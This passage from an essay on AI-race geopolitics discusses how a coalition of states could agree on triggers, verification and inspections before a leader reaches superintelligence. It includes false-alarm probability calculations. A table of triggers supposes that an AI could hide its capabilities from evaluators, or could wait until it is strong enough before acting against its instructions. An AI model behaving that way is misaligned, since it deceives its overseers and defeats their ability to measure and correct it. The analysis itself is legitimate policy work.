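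The forecast is less certain if AI stops improving before it can automate research. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* acknowledges that many other factors would then matter. In that case, a coalition that had acted early would have made sacrifices to guard against a threat that never arose.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that a race could lead to war but think the race is avoidable. They argue that a state can race to superintelligence without a significant risk of war only if its rivals don't know how important superintelligence is, can't see the project or think they can still win. The first condition contradicts the usual reason for racing, which is that everyone understands the stakes. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would be enormous. The third condition requires a close race, in which the leader can't be sure of winning either.

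Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the others do and races only because it expects them to race. Their remedy is verification, which they think is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with how companies develop AI now, since the same data centre can train a frontier model and run it for customers.

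### Agreeing on a trigger

A coalition could wait until a danger appears to decide what to do, or its members could agree beforehand on a trigger, an event that obliges them to respond. A public trigger would help with the problem in the last row of the dating table, where relying on private estimates makes resistance collapse about eight months earlier.

An agreement in advance also shortens the delay before the coalition can act, so it can set the trigger higher. If the others' strength is constant, the leader's measured strength at the trigger should be no more than

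break-even strength / 2^(delay / doubling time)

The delay includes both the time the coalition needs to form and the lag in its measurements. Suppose the leader keeps new models secret for three months and the coalition takes six months to form. The total delay is nine months, so the parties would have to start when the leader's measured strength reached about 3.6, while the leader still looked weaker than all of them combined. If an advance agreement reduced the six months to one, they could wait until the leader's measured strength reached 4.8.

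Nobody can measure strength directly, so the trigger would have to be something else.

| Possible trigger | How others could check it | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing hardware | Chip records, inspections and satellite images | Better methods get more from the same chips |
| Score on agreed tests | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | An AI could hide what it can do |
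| Share of AI research done by AI | Company records and interviews with staff | There is no natural threshold, and companies may count differently |
| An AI acting against its instructions | Incident reports | A cautious AI may wait until it is strong enough |

*Triple Risk* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Hardware is easier to count, but it is only part of a leader's strength.

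A leader can also avoid crossing any particular line. Delaney describes how the United States could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs so gradually that China never had an obvious moment to intervene. But an exact line may not be necessary. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but Delaney thinks Russia is still more careful than it would be if it expected no response. Ambiguity is less useful within a coalition, whose members need to know when to act together.

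False alarms could be common even with a good test. Suppose the leader has a 2 per cent chance of becoming dangerous in any given month, and a monthly test detects this 90 per cent of the time but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months when nothing is wrong. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would be real. If a second, independent test with the same error rates confirmed the alarm, the probability that it was real would rise to 87 per cent. If the second test took a month, the leader would become about 6 per cent stronger in the meantime, but avoiding an unnecessary war would be worth the delay.

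The coalition also has to decide who judges the evidence. Suppose each of ten states would recognise a real danger 60 per cent of the time and wrongly see danger 5 per cent of the time.

| States that must agree before the coalition acts | Chance that it acts on a real danger | Chance that it acts on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | 40% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% |
| 6 | 63% | Almost 0 |
| 10 | Under 1% | Almost 0 |

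These numbers support the 30 per cent threshold in the multi-state proposal, but they are based on the assumption that the states judge independently and honestly. If all ten relied on the same intelligence report, an error in it could mislead them all, and three states that envied the leader's wealth could claim a danger that didn't exist. A panel of technical experts might be more honest, but governments would still have to decide whether to believe it.

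A coalition that waits until the danger appears to decide whether to act can consider things that nobody foresaw when drafting the rules, but it needs time to think. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, as believing that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". If AI made events move ten times faster, the whole crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

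A trigger could oblige the leader to pause and admit inspectors, and governments would then decide on any further response. This would be safer than an automatic attack, which would give the leader a strong reason to hide its progress or strike first. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 could carry a request for an inspection, but both countries would still have to decide what to do if the other refused.

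A refusal would be useful evidence, though not proof. Suppose a dangerous project would turn inspectors away 80 per cent of the time, and a harmless one 20 per cent of the time, to protect its trade secrets. If the first alarm was 27 per cent likely to be real, a refusal raises the probability of danger to about 60 per cent. That might justify stopping chip deliveries, but fighting at once required 85 per cent in the earlier example.
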